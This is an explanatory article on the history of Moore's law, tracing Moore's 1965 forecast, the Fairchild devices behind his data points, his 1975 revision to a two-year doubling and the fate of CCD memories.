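# How chip progress slowed in stages: Moore's 1965 forecast, its 1975 revision and the end of Dennard scaling

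## What is being measured when chips are said to improve

Moore's law is the popular name for several long-running exponential trends in computer chips, not all of which Gordon Moore identified. Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling roughly every year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, forecast that growth in components per chip would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

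In the mid-2000s, clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, stopped rising after years of exponential growth, although component counts kept growing. Single processors began to improve much more slowly at single tasks. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the change at about 2004.

### Transistors, wafers and dies

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage at its gate turns a current through it on or off. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and the wiring between them on one small, flat piece of silicon. Silicon works well for this because it is a semiconductor, a material whose ability to conduct electricity changes when manufacturers add other elements such as phosphorus or boron.

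A circuit may also need resistors, which limit current, capacitors, which store charge, and diodes, which let current through in one direction only. Moore counted all of these, along with transistors, as "components". Many early integrated circuits had more resistors than transistors, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack points out in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). In later processors nearly everything is a transistor, so recent figures are usually transistor counts. The choice of unit still matters for a common type of memory chip that stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, because it has about twice as many components as transistors.

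Manufacturers cast silicon, which they get from sand, into a large cylinder and slice it into thin discs called wafers, according to *The building blocks of technology* by ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines for printing chips. They then print many copies of the same circuit side by side on each wafer and cut the wafer into pieces called dies, each of which carries one chip.

The printing is called photolithography. According to ASML, a machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Further steps etch the pattern into the material and drive charged atoms into the silicon to adjust where it conducts. Manufacturers repeat these steps for each layer, up to about 100 times for a modern chip.

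How much fits on a die depends largely on the line width, the width of the smallest features the machine can draw. If a component takes up a square 10 units wide and a new machine draws everything 30% narrower, the square becomes 7 units wide. Its area falls from 100 to 49, so about twice as many components fit into the same silicon. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) describes a 30% reduction in line width as the standard step from one manufacturing process to the next, known as a process generation or node. Halving the area is an ideal. In Intel figures that Flamm reproduces, the average area per transistor shrank by only 38% per generation over five generations, mainly because the wiring between transistors grew more complicated.

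A manufacturer can fit more components onto a chip by making finer lines, making the die larger, or using less of its area for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components from one another. Moore called the third method "circuit and device cleverness".

Larger dies have a lower yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. A single speck of dust can ruin a chip, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and a larger die is more likely to be hit. If 20 specks land at random on a wafer that holds 100 dies, about 82 dies should escape. If the same wafer holds 25 dies, each four times as large, only about 11 should escape, or 44%. Moore's economical chip was a compromise between fitting in more components and discarding more failed chips.

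### Six quantities under one name

*Moore's law* has come to stand for "whatever people want it to show", according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. At least six quantities are called Moore's law or confused with it.

Moore counted components per chip, but he chose the chips differently in 1965 and 1975. His 1965 figure was the number of components at which each component cost least, about 50 at the time. A manufacturer could have built a bigger circuit, but at a higher cost per component. Tuomi observes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that in 1975 Moore plotted the most complex chips instead of the most economical ones. The doubling time also depends on the kind of chip. Mack gives about two years for logic chips, such as processors, and about 18 months for memory chips, which consist of one simple cell repeated many times and are easier to design.

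A chip can also reasonably be dated in more than one way, which changes its position on a chart. Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip that customers could buy in 1976. Dating it by shipments, which are presumably a better guide to when it was cheapest to make, puts it closer to 1983.

Density is the number of components per unit of chip area. Doubling the area of a die without changing anything else doubles the component count but leaves the density unchanged. Writers often confuse density with component count. Tuomi cites a widely quoted 1992 version of Moore's law in which transistors per square inch double every 18 months, which leaves out the growth in chip size that Moore had included. Kressel, writing for the OECD, also defines the law by density, with a doubling roughly every two years and a matching fall in the cost of a transistor.

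That brings in cost per component, which Flamm writes as a product:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ number of transistors)

The second factor is the reciprocal of density, so density can increase without making transistors cheaper. If a new process doubles density but also doubles the cost of processing each square centimetre, transistors get smaller but cost the same. Intel's *Press Kit* includes both density and cost by defining the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

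Clock frequency measures speed rather than how much fits on a chip. The National Research Council compares it to a heart rate. A modern processor runs through several billion cycles per second. For some decades, under the rule known as Dennard scaling, smaller transistors also switched faster without making the chip hotter, so people came to think of frequency as part of Moore's law.

Advertisers and journalists then used frequency as a stand-in for performance, the amount of useful work a computer does in a given time. The National Research Council calls this misleading. For one processor running one program, the relation is:

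running time = number of instructions ÷ (instructions per cycle × clock frequency)

An instruction is a single basic operation, such as adding two numbers. According to Tuomi, the Intel 8088, an early personal-computer processor, needed about 12 cycles per instruction on average. The National Research Council found that later designs sustained slightly more than one instruction per cycle on many programs. At the same clock frequency of 3 billion cycles per second, a program of 6 billion instructions takes 24 seconds at 12 cycles per instruction but only two seconds at one cycle per instruction.

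Engineers measure performance by timing standard sets of programs, called benchmarks. The National Research Council used two, one with 12 programs that work mainly with whole numbers and one with 14 that do heavy decimal arithmetic. The scores are a good guide only for customers whose work resembles those programs. They also measure how fast one task finishes. A machine with many slow processors can handle more requests per second than one with a single fast processor, yet take longer over each request.

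The last of the six is computation per unit of energy. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), reports that it had doubled every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age, but only every 2.6 years after 2000. Those figures are for computers running at full capacity. Most computers spend most of their time idle or on standby, and Koomey found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016.

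These quantities are separate, so they can change pace in different years. Rupp's *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020) plots separate curves for transistor counts, clock frequency, single-task performance, power and the number of processors per chip. Flamm dates the stall in clock frequency to 2003–2004 and the end of the two-year cycle of process generations to 2014, and finds that the continued fall in cost per transistor became doubtful around 2012. The trend in Koomey's energy figures changes earlier than any of these. People can therefore give different years for the end of Moore's law while agreeing on the facts.

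### Doubling times and annual rates

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is the number of years it takes to double. After t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), so each year it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T). With a doubling time of two years, that factor is 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, so the quantity grows about 41% a year. The yearly rate is less than 50% because the second year's growth builds on the first's.

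| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold |
| 26 months | 38% | 25-fold |

Moore gave the 12-month doubling rate in 1965 and the 24-month rate in 1975. The most famous rate, 18 months, did not come from Moore, whom Tuomi quotes as saying "I never said 18 months". Semiconductor Engineering traces that figure to David House, an Intel executive. The 26-month rate comes from a magazine chart discussed in Tuomi's paper. The chart's caption gave a fourfold increase every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months, but its data doubled about every 26 months. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months produces a figure about four times as large as doubling every 26 months.

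The calculation can also be reversed to find the doubling time from transistor counts. By Tuomi's figures, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count grew by a factor of about 18,700, or 14.2 doublings, in 29 years, so the doubling time was just over two years. Had the count doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors, about 35 times the actual number.

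An average between two end points can hide changes in pace, though. Tuomi fitted trends to the whole range of Intel's processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, closer to 33 months after that, and about 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s. Much of the catching up at the end came from adding memory, which packs more densely than logic, to the processor's own die.

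### Contributors multiply and doublings add

Most of these trends are products of several factors. The number of components per chip, for instance, is density times area. If finer lines raise density 8-fold over some period and dies grow 4-fold in area, the component count rises 32-fold. Doublings are the natural unit for dividing up the credit because they add. In this example, finer lines contribute three of the five doublings and larger dies contribute two, so finer lines account for three fifths of the growth.

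The same holds for rates. A quantity with doubling time T goes through 1/T doublings a year, so for two contributors

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

According to Tuomi, Moore explained that the 18-month figure came from a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock frequency. If performance is proportional to both, which is a generous assumption, the growth in components accounts for half a doubling a year. Doubling every 18 months requires two thirds of a doubling a year, so clock frequency has to account for the remaining sixth by doubling every six years.

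If clock frequency stops rising, the product goes back to doubling every two years and grows 32-fold in ten years instead of 102-fold, even though the component count grows as fast as before. A trend can therefore slow sharply when one contributor stops growing, even a fairly small one, while the others keep growing as before.

One factor can also offset part of the gain from the others. Mack estimated in 2015 that the cost of processing a given area of silicon had risen by about 10% a year over the previous decade, while the area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so each transistor still became about 17.5% cheaper every year. At that rate of shrinkage, processing costs would have had to rise by a third each year to stop transistors getting cheaper.

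## 1959 to 1965: five data points and a doubling every year

The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the semiconductor industry for its 35th anniversary issue, in April 1965. Integrated circuits were only a few years old, and most of the buyers were military. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that other customers had several objections. They could no longer test each transistor and resistor separately. They also expected yields to be close to zero. Manufacturers were making single transistors at yields of 10 to 20%, so critics calculated the yield of an eight-transistor circuit as 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one working circuit in 390,000.

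That calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in practice faults cluster, because a badly processed patch of a wafer ruins many neighbouring parts and leaves other patches untouched. Moore wrote that by 1965 ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable to those of individual devices.

The article began as *The future of integrated electronics* (1965), a 19-page internal paper Moore wrote at Fairchild. It was meant to encourage the company's customers to design the newest chips into their computers, according to Laws (2015) in *Moore's Law@50*. Moore had already presented the prediction to a local professional society on 2 December 1964, according to Live Science's *Science history*. The forecast therefore came from someone whose company sold chips, and its main claim was that chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics.

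Accounts differ on how far this had already happened. The historian David Brock writes in the Computer History Museum's *Core 2015* that by 1963 Fairchild's simple digital chips cost less to make than the separate parts of an equivalent circuit. Moore recalled in 2006 that integrated circuits still cost significantly more than circuits built from individual components, too much for commercial use. Prices are a poor guide to costs here because Moore's colleague Robert Noyce decided in 1964 to sell Fairchild's simplest chips below cost, hoping to build demand.

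### Why each year had a cheapest size of circuit

Moore argued that a piece of silicon in a package costs about the same whether it carries two components or ten, so in very simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But every added component can fail and ruin the whole circuit. Beyond a certain size, falling yield adds more to the cost than sharing the silicon and package saves, and the cost per component rises again. The graph of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped.

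An invented example shows how the lowest point of the curve moves. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 on every circuit it attempts, whatever its size, and each component has a 2% chance of a fault that ruins the circuit. A better process then cuts that chance to 1%.

| Components in the circuit | Cost per working component, 2% fault chance | Cost per working component, 1% fault chance |
|---|---|---|
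| 10 | $1.22 | $1.11 |
| 50 | $0.55 | $0.33 |
| 100 | $0.75 | $0.27 |
| 200 | $2.84 | $0.37 |

The better process raises the number of components at which cost per component is lowest from about 50 to about 100, and halves that cost. A manufacturer that keeps making ten-component circuits saves only 9%. Companies must also build bigger circuits to get most of the benefit, which is why Moore could assume the market would pay for growing complexity.

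Moore estimated in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law* (1995) that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about ten components, and that costs "skyrocketed" for anything more complex. By 1965 the lowest cost per component was in circuits with 50 components. Moore forecast that by 1970 it would be in circuits with 1,000, and that each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, provided that manufacturers could produce such circuits in moderate quantities. A 1,000-component circuit would then cost twice as much as a 50-component circuit did in 1965 and hold 20 times as many components.

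In *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, Murphy (1964) of Bell Telephone Laboratories studied the same trade-off and derived a general relation between cost and size for a circuit of identical components. The relation included yield, component density and assembly cost. Unlike the critics' eight-transistor calculation, it also allowed the density of defects to vary from chip to chip.

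### The devices behind the five points

Moore's second graph shows the growth in complexity with five unlabelled points between 1959 and 1965, each giving the number of components in one real device. In his 1995 speech, Moore explained that costs rose so steeply past the cheapest size that the most complex circuit of any year could not be much bigger than the cheapest one. He could therefore use actual products to approximate the low points of the cost curves.

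The first point was a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959. The company made it with the planar process, which builds a device into the flat surface of the silicon, and then extended the process to whole circuits. According to Moore, the last point, for 1965, was a device of about 60 components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but was not yet selling.

For half a century, nobody outside Fairchild seems to have known which devices the points represented. Harry Sello, who worked for Moore, had photographed seven chips in the late 1960s for a talk on the trend, but could later identify only a couple of them. After Sello died in 2017, his widow found a memo in Moore's handwriting with a sketch of seven rectangles and some part numbers. Laws recognised the photograph's layout in the sketch, counted the components in each device and compared the counts with the graph (*Madeleine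 Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, 2019).

| Year on the graph | Fairchild device | Function | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 2N697 | Single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | Micrologic Type G | Logic gate with three inputs | 7 |
| 1963 | Micrologic Type S (probably) | Half of one stage of a shift register, which passes bits along a row | 18 |
| 1964 | 945 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 33 or 34 |
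| 1965 | 958 | Decade counter, which counts in tens | 58 |

Four of the five match, but for 1963 the graph shows about 18 components, while the photograph shows a chip called Type R, in which Laws counted 33. Laws suggests that Moore had plotted the Type S, with ten transistors and eight resistors, and that Sello could not find one to photograph. A simpler explanation may be that the Type R had only 20 components, as listed in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *Photograph of chips representing the increase in bipolar integrated circuit complexity* (1968), which would put it almost on Moore's point.

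A smaller discrepancy concerns 1962. Moore remembered the first integrated circuit on the graph as having ten components (four transistors and six resistors), but the Type G had seven. The notebook covering 1963 to 1965 might settle these questions, but it is missing from the museum's set.

According to EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices*, the MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo guidance computer ordered 100 of the 1962 gates that February at $43.50 each. That is about $6 per component. By 1965 the Apollo programme had bought some 200,000, at an average of $20 to $30.

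### From 64 components to 65,000

Moore drew the vertical axis in powers of two, so each step up is one doubling and steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The single transistor sits at 2⁰ (1) and the decade counter just below 2⁶ (64), about six doublings in six years. Extending the line another ten years, to 1975, adds ten doublings and gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536 components, which Moore rounded to 65,000.

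Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that an average growth rate depends only on the first and last points of a series, because everything in between cancels out when one averages the yearly changes. Moore's three middle points show that growth was fairly steady, but they don't affect the average, which depends heavily on the choice of end points.

| From | To | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
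|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component, 1959 | 64 components, 1965 | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| 7 components, 1962 gate | 58 components, 1965 counter | 11.8 months | 1,150-fold |
| 18 components, 1963 | 58 components, 1965 counter | 14.2 months | 350-fold |
| 10 components, cheapest size in 1962 | 50 components, cheapest size in 1965 | 15.5 months | 210-fold |
| 50 components, cheapest size in 1965 | 1,000 components, forecast for 1970 | 13.9 months | 400-fold |
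| 1,000 components, forecast for 1970 | 65,000 components, forecast for 1975 | 10 months | 4,200-fold |

Moore was forecasting the cheapest size, so the cheapest sizes in 1962 and 1965 are arguably the best basis for a forecast. They give the slowest rate in the table, a doubling every 15.5 months. From 50 components in 1965, that rate leads to about 10,700 in 1975, while a doubling every 12 months leads to about 51,000.

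The single transistor is the weakest starting point. It is not an integrated circuit, and because a device cannot have fewer than one component, it fixes the bottom of the line whatever its date. Moore justified including it as the first transistor typical of the technology that went into integrated circuits. Its date is also uncertain, since the museum's catalogue puts the planar 2N697 in 1960, which would shorten the doubling time to about ten months.

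Moore's two forecasts do not quite agree. Doubling every year from 64 components in 1965 gives about 2,000 in 1970, twice the figure in the article. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that growth would speed up after 1970. More likely, Moore read a round number off a graph whose scale was marked in powers of ten.

Because the component counts are so small, minor differences in a circuit's design can also change the calculated growth rate. If the first circuit on the graph had ten components, as Moore remembered, rather than seven, the doubling time from that circuit to 1965 rises from 11.8 months to 14.2.

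Farmer and Lafond offer a way to estimate how wide the margin of error should have been. Their model assumes that a technology improves at a constant average rate with random variation from year to year, and that the effects of good and bad years accumulate. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, measured in natural logarithms, and a forecaster estimates the average rate from m years of data and looks τ years ahead, then

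expected squared error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from random changes that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which matters more the longer the forecast. With six years of data (m = 6) and a ten-year forecast (τ = 10), the two terms are 10 and 16.7, so more than 60% of the expected squared error comes from estimating the rate from such a short record.

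Moore's five points are too few to estimate K reliably. Farmer and Lafond's value for transistor costs over 38 years, 0.24, is a rough substitute because it describes costs, not component counts. With that value, their formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. When they tested the formula on 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, which widens the factor to nearly 6. On that basis, a reasonable forecast for 1975 would have been a range of about 11,000 to 375,000 components, with roughly a one-in-three chance that the actual count would fall outside it.

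So the data supported a forecast of very fast growth, at least about 200-fold in ten years on any of these readings. They were not enough to distinguish a doubling time of 12 months from one of 15. They also provided little evidence about whether circuits with tens of thousands of components would meet obstacles that circuits with 58 had not, so Moore needed an engineering argument for that.

### Whether such a chip could be built

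Moore's calculation used line widths that manufacturers had already achieved. They could place transistors two mils (thousandths of an inch) apart, and a two-mil square could instead hold a few diodes or a resistor. That spacing allows 500 components per inch and 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit into about a quarter of a square inch.

A square of that area is half an inch on each side. Wafers at the time were "usually an inch or more in diameter", and a one-inch wafer has room for only one such square. Moore nevertheless thought that manufacturers could fit the whole circuit onto one wafer. His estimate also left no space for wiring between components, so he proposed running the wiring above them in several layers of metal separated by insulating films, a technique engineers were already developing. The 1965 case for 65,000 components thus relied on larger dies and less wasted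 area, and did not require finer lines.

It did need a large improvement in yield. In the invented example above, the cheapest circuit has 50 components when one component in 50 has a fatal fault. For 65,000 to be the cheapest size, only one in 65,000 could be faulty, a 1,300-fold improvement. Moore saw no law of nature that prevented this, and wrote that manufacturers could reach yields of 100% without new fundamental research. They had little reason to try at the time, because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. His argument shows that high yields were possible in principle, but not that manufacturers would reach them within ten years, and the article gives no separate estimate of how fast faults were declining.

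Moore also asked whether tens of thousands of components on one chip would overheat. He wrote that a fast computer of the day would "glow brightly" if it were shrunk to the volume of its components alone. He expected chips to avoid overheating because they are flat, so every source of heat lies close to a surface that can be cooled. Most of the power also goes into charging and discharging the wiring, which is short when a function occupies a small area.

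Moore added that shrinking a chip's dimensions lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues turned this observation into exact scaling rules in the 1970s. It did not apply to the 65,000-component chip as Moore described it, because that chip kept its existing dimensions. The article contains no estimate of how much heat such a chip would produce.

### How confident Moore was

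In 1965 Moore wrote that the rate could certainly be expected to continue in the short term, "if not to increase". He was less sure about the longer term, but expected the rate to stay roughly the same for ten years or more. The article gives no range around its figure of 65,000.

Moore later described the forecast more modestly. "I did not expect much precision in this estimate", Moore told lithography engineers in the 1995 speech, explaining that the aim had been to show that the technology had a future. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) quotes Moore as having "blindly extrapolated" the trend. Moore made these remarks decades afterwards, when the forecast was already famous and modesty carried no risk. Still, they fit an article that was written to win over customers and whose figures for 1970 and 1975 follow different growth rates.

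Other people in the industry made forecasts at a conference in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later combined the three forecasts, which implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000. At least one of them had to be badly wrong.

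Fairchild was struggling to make a handful of gates when Moore heard the two predictions, and he thought Haggerty's figure was perceptive and Knowles's ridiculous. Haggerty's figure turned out to be far too low, and the industry reached Knowles's.

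## 1975: Moore takes the trend apart and halves the rate

When his ten-year forecast ended, Moore compared it with the chips manufacturers had built. He presented the comparison, and an analysis of where the growth had come from, at the 1975 International Electron Devices Meeting, a conference for chip engineers. One source of that growth was nearly exhausted, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two.

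### How the 1965 forecast turned out

The most complex device on Moore's updated graph was a charge-coupled memory chip, which stores bits as packets of electric charge and moves them along rows. It held 16,384 bits, and Moore counted two components for each, about 32,000 in all. His 1965 line projected 65,000 for 1975, so the industry was one doubling short, or about a year late. Going from 64 components to 32,768 takes nine doublings, so the count doubled about every 13 months on average over the decade. The slower trend through the cheapest circuits of 1962 and 1965 would have projected about 10,700 components, roughly a third of the actual count and a larger proportional error.

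This good score depends heavily on one unusual chip. Kornstein, in *The CCD Memory in Microcomputer Systems*, compares Intel's 16K CCD with the dynamic random access memories (DRAMs) of the time, which stored 4,096 bits using one transistor and one capacitor per bit. Each of these DRAMs had about 8,000 components. Using one as the 1975 data point puts the result three doublings below the 1965 line and lengthens the average doubling time for the decade to 17 months.

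The graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore (1979), in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, explained that he could not find any products from those years that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could build. Bigger circuits needed more connections than a package could provide. When engineers divided a computer into large blocks, almost every block was different, so each needed its own design but sold in small numbers. Moore remembered discussing how to design, make and test several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of 10 to 100. In a conversation that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, he said the industry built only about 10,000 computers a year, so the cost of design outweighed everything else.

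Manufacturers avoided the problem by finding other products. An electronic calculator needed only about four chips and sold in large quantities. Memory was an even better product for manufacturers, because every digital system needs it. Memory chips also contain circuits that select the right cell, which reduces the number of outside connections.

Moore's curve is therefore an upper limit, and most chips were well below it. When he plotted the products that Intel introduced in 1977 and 1978, few were close to the limit and many were below it by large factors. The best chips on sale between 1965 and 1968 would presumably also have fallen below the line. The evidence for steady annual doubling thus comes from the years before 1965 and after 1968, with a straight line connecting the two periods.

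Moore worried in 1979 that the same problem was coming back. The work of defining, designing and laying out a complex chip was doubling every two years and eight months. With wages and other costs rising 10% a year, design costs were doubling about every two years, as fast as he expected component counts to grow. He did not know what the industry would do with a million transistors on a chip, other than make memory.

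### Where the sixteen doublings came from

A rise from one component in 1959 to about 65,000 in 1975 is sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Moore measured two of the contributors, larger dies and finer lines. The largest dies had grown about 20-fold in area. To measure the lines, he averaged their width with that of the spaces between them, since a component needs room for both. The first integrated circuits, in 1961, had lines one mil (about 25 micrometres) wide, and the 1975 CCD had lines of 5 micrometres. Lines a fifth as wide fit 25 times as many components into the same area. Moore's fitted trend, extended over the full sixteen years, gave a 32-fold increase in density.

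Together, larger dies and finer lines explain a 640-fold increase (20 × 32). That leaves a factor of about 100, which Moore attributed to circuit and device cleverness. Designers had wasted less area and had made the components themselves closer to the smallest size the process allowed. Converting his factors into doublings gives the following rates.

| Contributor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Share of doublings | Growth per year | Doubling time |
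|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20-fold | 4.3 | 27% | 21% | 44 months |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 31% | 24% | 38 months |
| Cleverness | 102-fold | 6.7 | 42% | 34% | 29 months |
| All three | 65,536-fold | 16.0 | 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| Larger dies and finer lines only | 640-fold | 9.3 | 58% | 50% | 21 months |

Cleverness was the largest of the three factors. If it stopped while the other two continued at the same pace, growth would fall from one doubling a year to 0.58, or one every 20.6 months. Moore got two years by rounding the other two factors' share of the progress down to half. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he explained that larger dies and finer lines had supplied "more like 60 percent", but that he had not trusted the data enough to use that figure.

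Moore calculated the contribution of cleverness by dividing the total by the other two factors, so an error in any of those three numbers changes the result. For example, the total of 65,000 comes from the trend line, and the actual chip had half as many components. Using the actual count reduces the contribution of cleverness to about 50-fold.

The starting point matters even more. Moore included the single transistor of 1959 in the growth of components but left it out of the trend in line widths because its dimensions were very conservative. He had designed it himself, and in 1995 he said its metal lines were three mils wide and five mils apart, an average of four mils, or about 100 micrometres. If the 1975 chip had 5-micrometre spaces as well as 5-micrometre lines, dimensions shrank 20-fold between the two devices, enough to raise density 400-fold instead of 32-fold. That would leave only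 about 8-fold for cleverness, so much of the hundredfold gain Moore attributed to it may reflect how coarsely he had drawn the first transistor.

The 20.6-month figure depends only on the trends in die area and line width, both of which Moore could measure on integrated circuits. The size of this remainder does not affect it.

The breakdown also shows that the industry came close to the 1965 forecast, but not in the way Moore had described. His 1975 trend in die area reaches 90,000 square mils in 1980, which implies about 35,000 in 1975. In 1965 he had allowed a quarter of a square inch, seven times as much. Finer lines, which he had not relied on in 1965, made up much of the difference.

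### Why Moore expected cleverness to run out

The 16K CCD had very little wasted area left to remove. Kornstein describes it as 64 rows of 256 bits, with a series of gates across each row. A positive voltage on a gate creates a pocket in the silicon beneath it, called a potential well, that can hold a packet of electrons. A full pocket and an empty one represent the two values of a bit.

To move the bit, the chip raises the voltage on the next gates, which widens the pocket and spreads the charge beneath them. It then lowers the voltage on the first gate, which pushes the charge forward. All 64 rows shift together, and each shift brings the next bit in every row to the read and write circuits. Kornstein compares the arrangement to a rotating cylinder with 64 tracks.

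An ordinary transistor needs a region on each side of the gate for current to enter and leave, and usually metal contacts to those regions. The storage cells of a CCD have neither. Moore pointed out that their gates could therefore sit as close together as the manufacturing process allowed.

Moore judged that better packing was unlikely to increase density by as much as another factor of four, and then only in chips that pass data along in series, as CCDs do. He took four, or two more doublings, as the limit for cleverness in general. Cleverness had been adding about 0.42 doublings a year, so at that pace it would run out in just under five years. This agrees with his forecast that the doubling time would reach two years "by the end of the decade". In later accounts Moore described the CCD as having no room left, a stronger claim than he made in 1975.

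The Computer History Museum's *1965* instead attributes the revision to newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. This does not fit Moore's argument, because he was forecasting the upper limit, and the chip at the top of his graph was a memory. Adding less dense chips further down would not have lowered the limit.

Moore expected the other two contributors, larger dies and finer lines, to continue. Larger dies required fewer defects, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to reducing defects as long as the savings justified the effort. He expected no basic problems with finer lines until the average of line widths and spaces reached about one micrometre. Going from 5 micrometres to 1 raises density 25-fold, which would take about 15 years at the previous rate. He thought electron beams or X-rays could draw such fine patterns.

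Moore was less careful about wafers. In 1975 he wrote that they had grown about as fast as dies and could be expected to keep growing. He recalled in 2006 that a colleague at Intel had later told him this extrapolation implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The industry was using wafers of 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches, in 2006.

### The memories that Intel never sold

Moore expected the growth rate to hold for five more years, even though the chip at the top of the graph had little room for improvement, because he knew what Intel was developing. According to *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, the company was about to announce a 64K CCD, which he would have counted as more than 128,000 components, and was working on a 256K one. He expected these to keep the industry doubling the number of components per chip every year for a while.

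Engineers at other companies were also optimistic about CCDs. In *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory* (1976), Amelio, of Fairchild's research laboratory, expected 64K CCDs to store three or four times as many bits per unit area as one-transistor DRAMs, at about a quarter of the price. He predicted that by 1980 manufacturers would ship more bits of CCD memory than of any other semiconductor memory. A CCD is slower than random access memory because it has to shift data into position before reading it, so Amelio reckoned that it had to be two to four times cheaper to be worth buying.

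Then customers began to report errors in memory chips that nobody could reproduce. *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories* (May and Woods, 1979) traced them to the packaging materials, which contained a few parts per million of uranium and thorium. These elements give off alpha particles as they decay, and a single particle entering the die could free enough electrons near a storage cell to change the bit. The chip suffered no lasting damage, so it would pass a later test.

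DRAMs had the same problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive. Intel used its CCDs to study the errors and test remedies. According to Moore, Intel never introduced a second CCD memory. Light also frees electrons in silicon, so the same sensitivity makes CCDs good image sensors, and they later succeeded in cameras.

Moore's account covers only Intel, and larger CCD memories were possible despite radiation. *A block organized 64-kbit CCD memory* (Varshney and Venkataswaran, 1978) describes a working 64K chip measuring 4.4 by 5.8 millimetres. According to the Computer History Museum's *1977*, many vendors announced CCD memories in the 1970s, but the memories failed in the marketplace.

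The 1978 chip also casts doubt on the idea that CCDs would have kept the industry doubling every year. At two components per bit, it had about 131,000 components. Doubling every year from the 1975 chip would have required 262,000 by 1978, while larger dies and finer lines alone would have produced 110,000. One chip is weak evidence, and its date is the publication date of a journal article. Still, its component count is much closer to the slower trend, so growth might have slowed even if CCD memories had sold well.

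The change of slope was hard to see at the time. In January 1979 Moore still expected it to come "at about the present time", although he later concluded that it had come in 1975. Memory sizes rose in fourfold steps, from 4K to 16K to 64K, so three years of data could include only one or two new points. His 1979 graph also included a magnetic bubble memory, a type of device that stored bits as tiny magnetised regions and failed commercially. It was not a silicon circuit of the kind he had been counting.

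### What the calculation should have led Moore to say

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore later said that he should have started the new slope at once, from the 32,000 components of the 16K CCD, and based it only on larger dies and finer lines. He had let "too much information" about Intel's plans override his own reasoning. The table compares the forecast he said he should have made with the alternatives. Its second row approximates his published forecast by placing the whole change of slope in 1980.

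| Assumption, starting from 32,768 components in 1975 | Components in 1985 | Components in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year throughout | 34 million | 34 billion |
| Doubling every year until 1980, then every two years | 5.9 million | 190 million |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 1.0 million | 34 million |
| Larger dies and finer lines only (every 20.6 months) | 1.9 million | 106 million |

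In 1995 Moore expected the first 64-megabit DRAM to go on sale that year or the next. Such a chip has about 67 million transistors, or 134 million components if capacitors are included. Taking 1995 as the date, the average doubling time since 1975 was 21.8 months for transistors and 20 months for components. His breakdown implies 20.6 months, which is closer to both figures than the two years he published.

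Moore's published forecast contained two errors that partly cancelled out. He delayed the change of slope, which raised the forecast for 1980 to about a million components, more than four times the 250,000 that an immediate change would have given. After that, the forecast grew too slowly, doubling only every two years, which narrowed the gap. By 1995 it was about 40% above the number of components in the new DRAM, though nearly three times the number of transistors, which is what Moore plotted.

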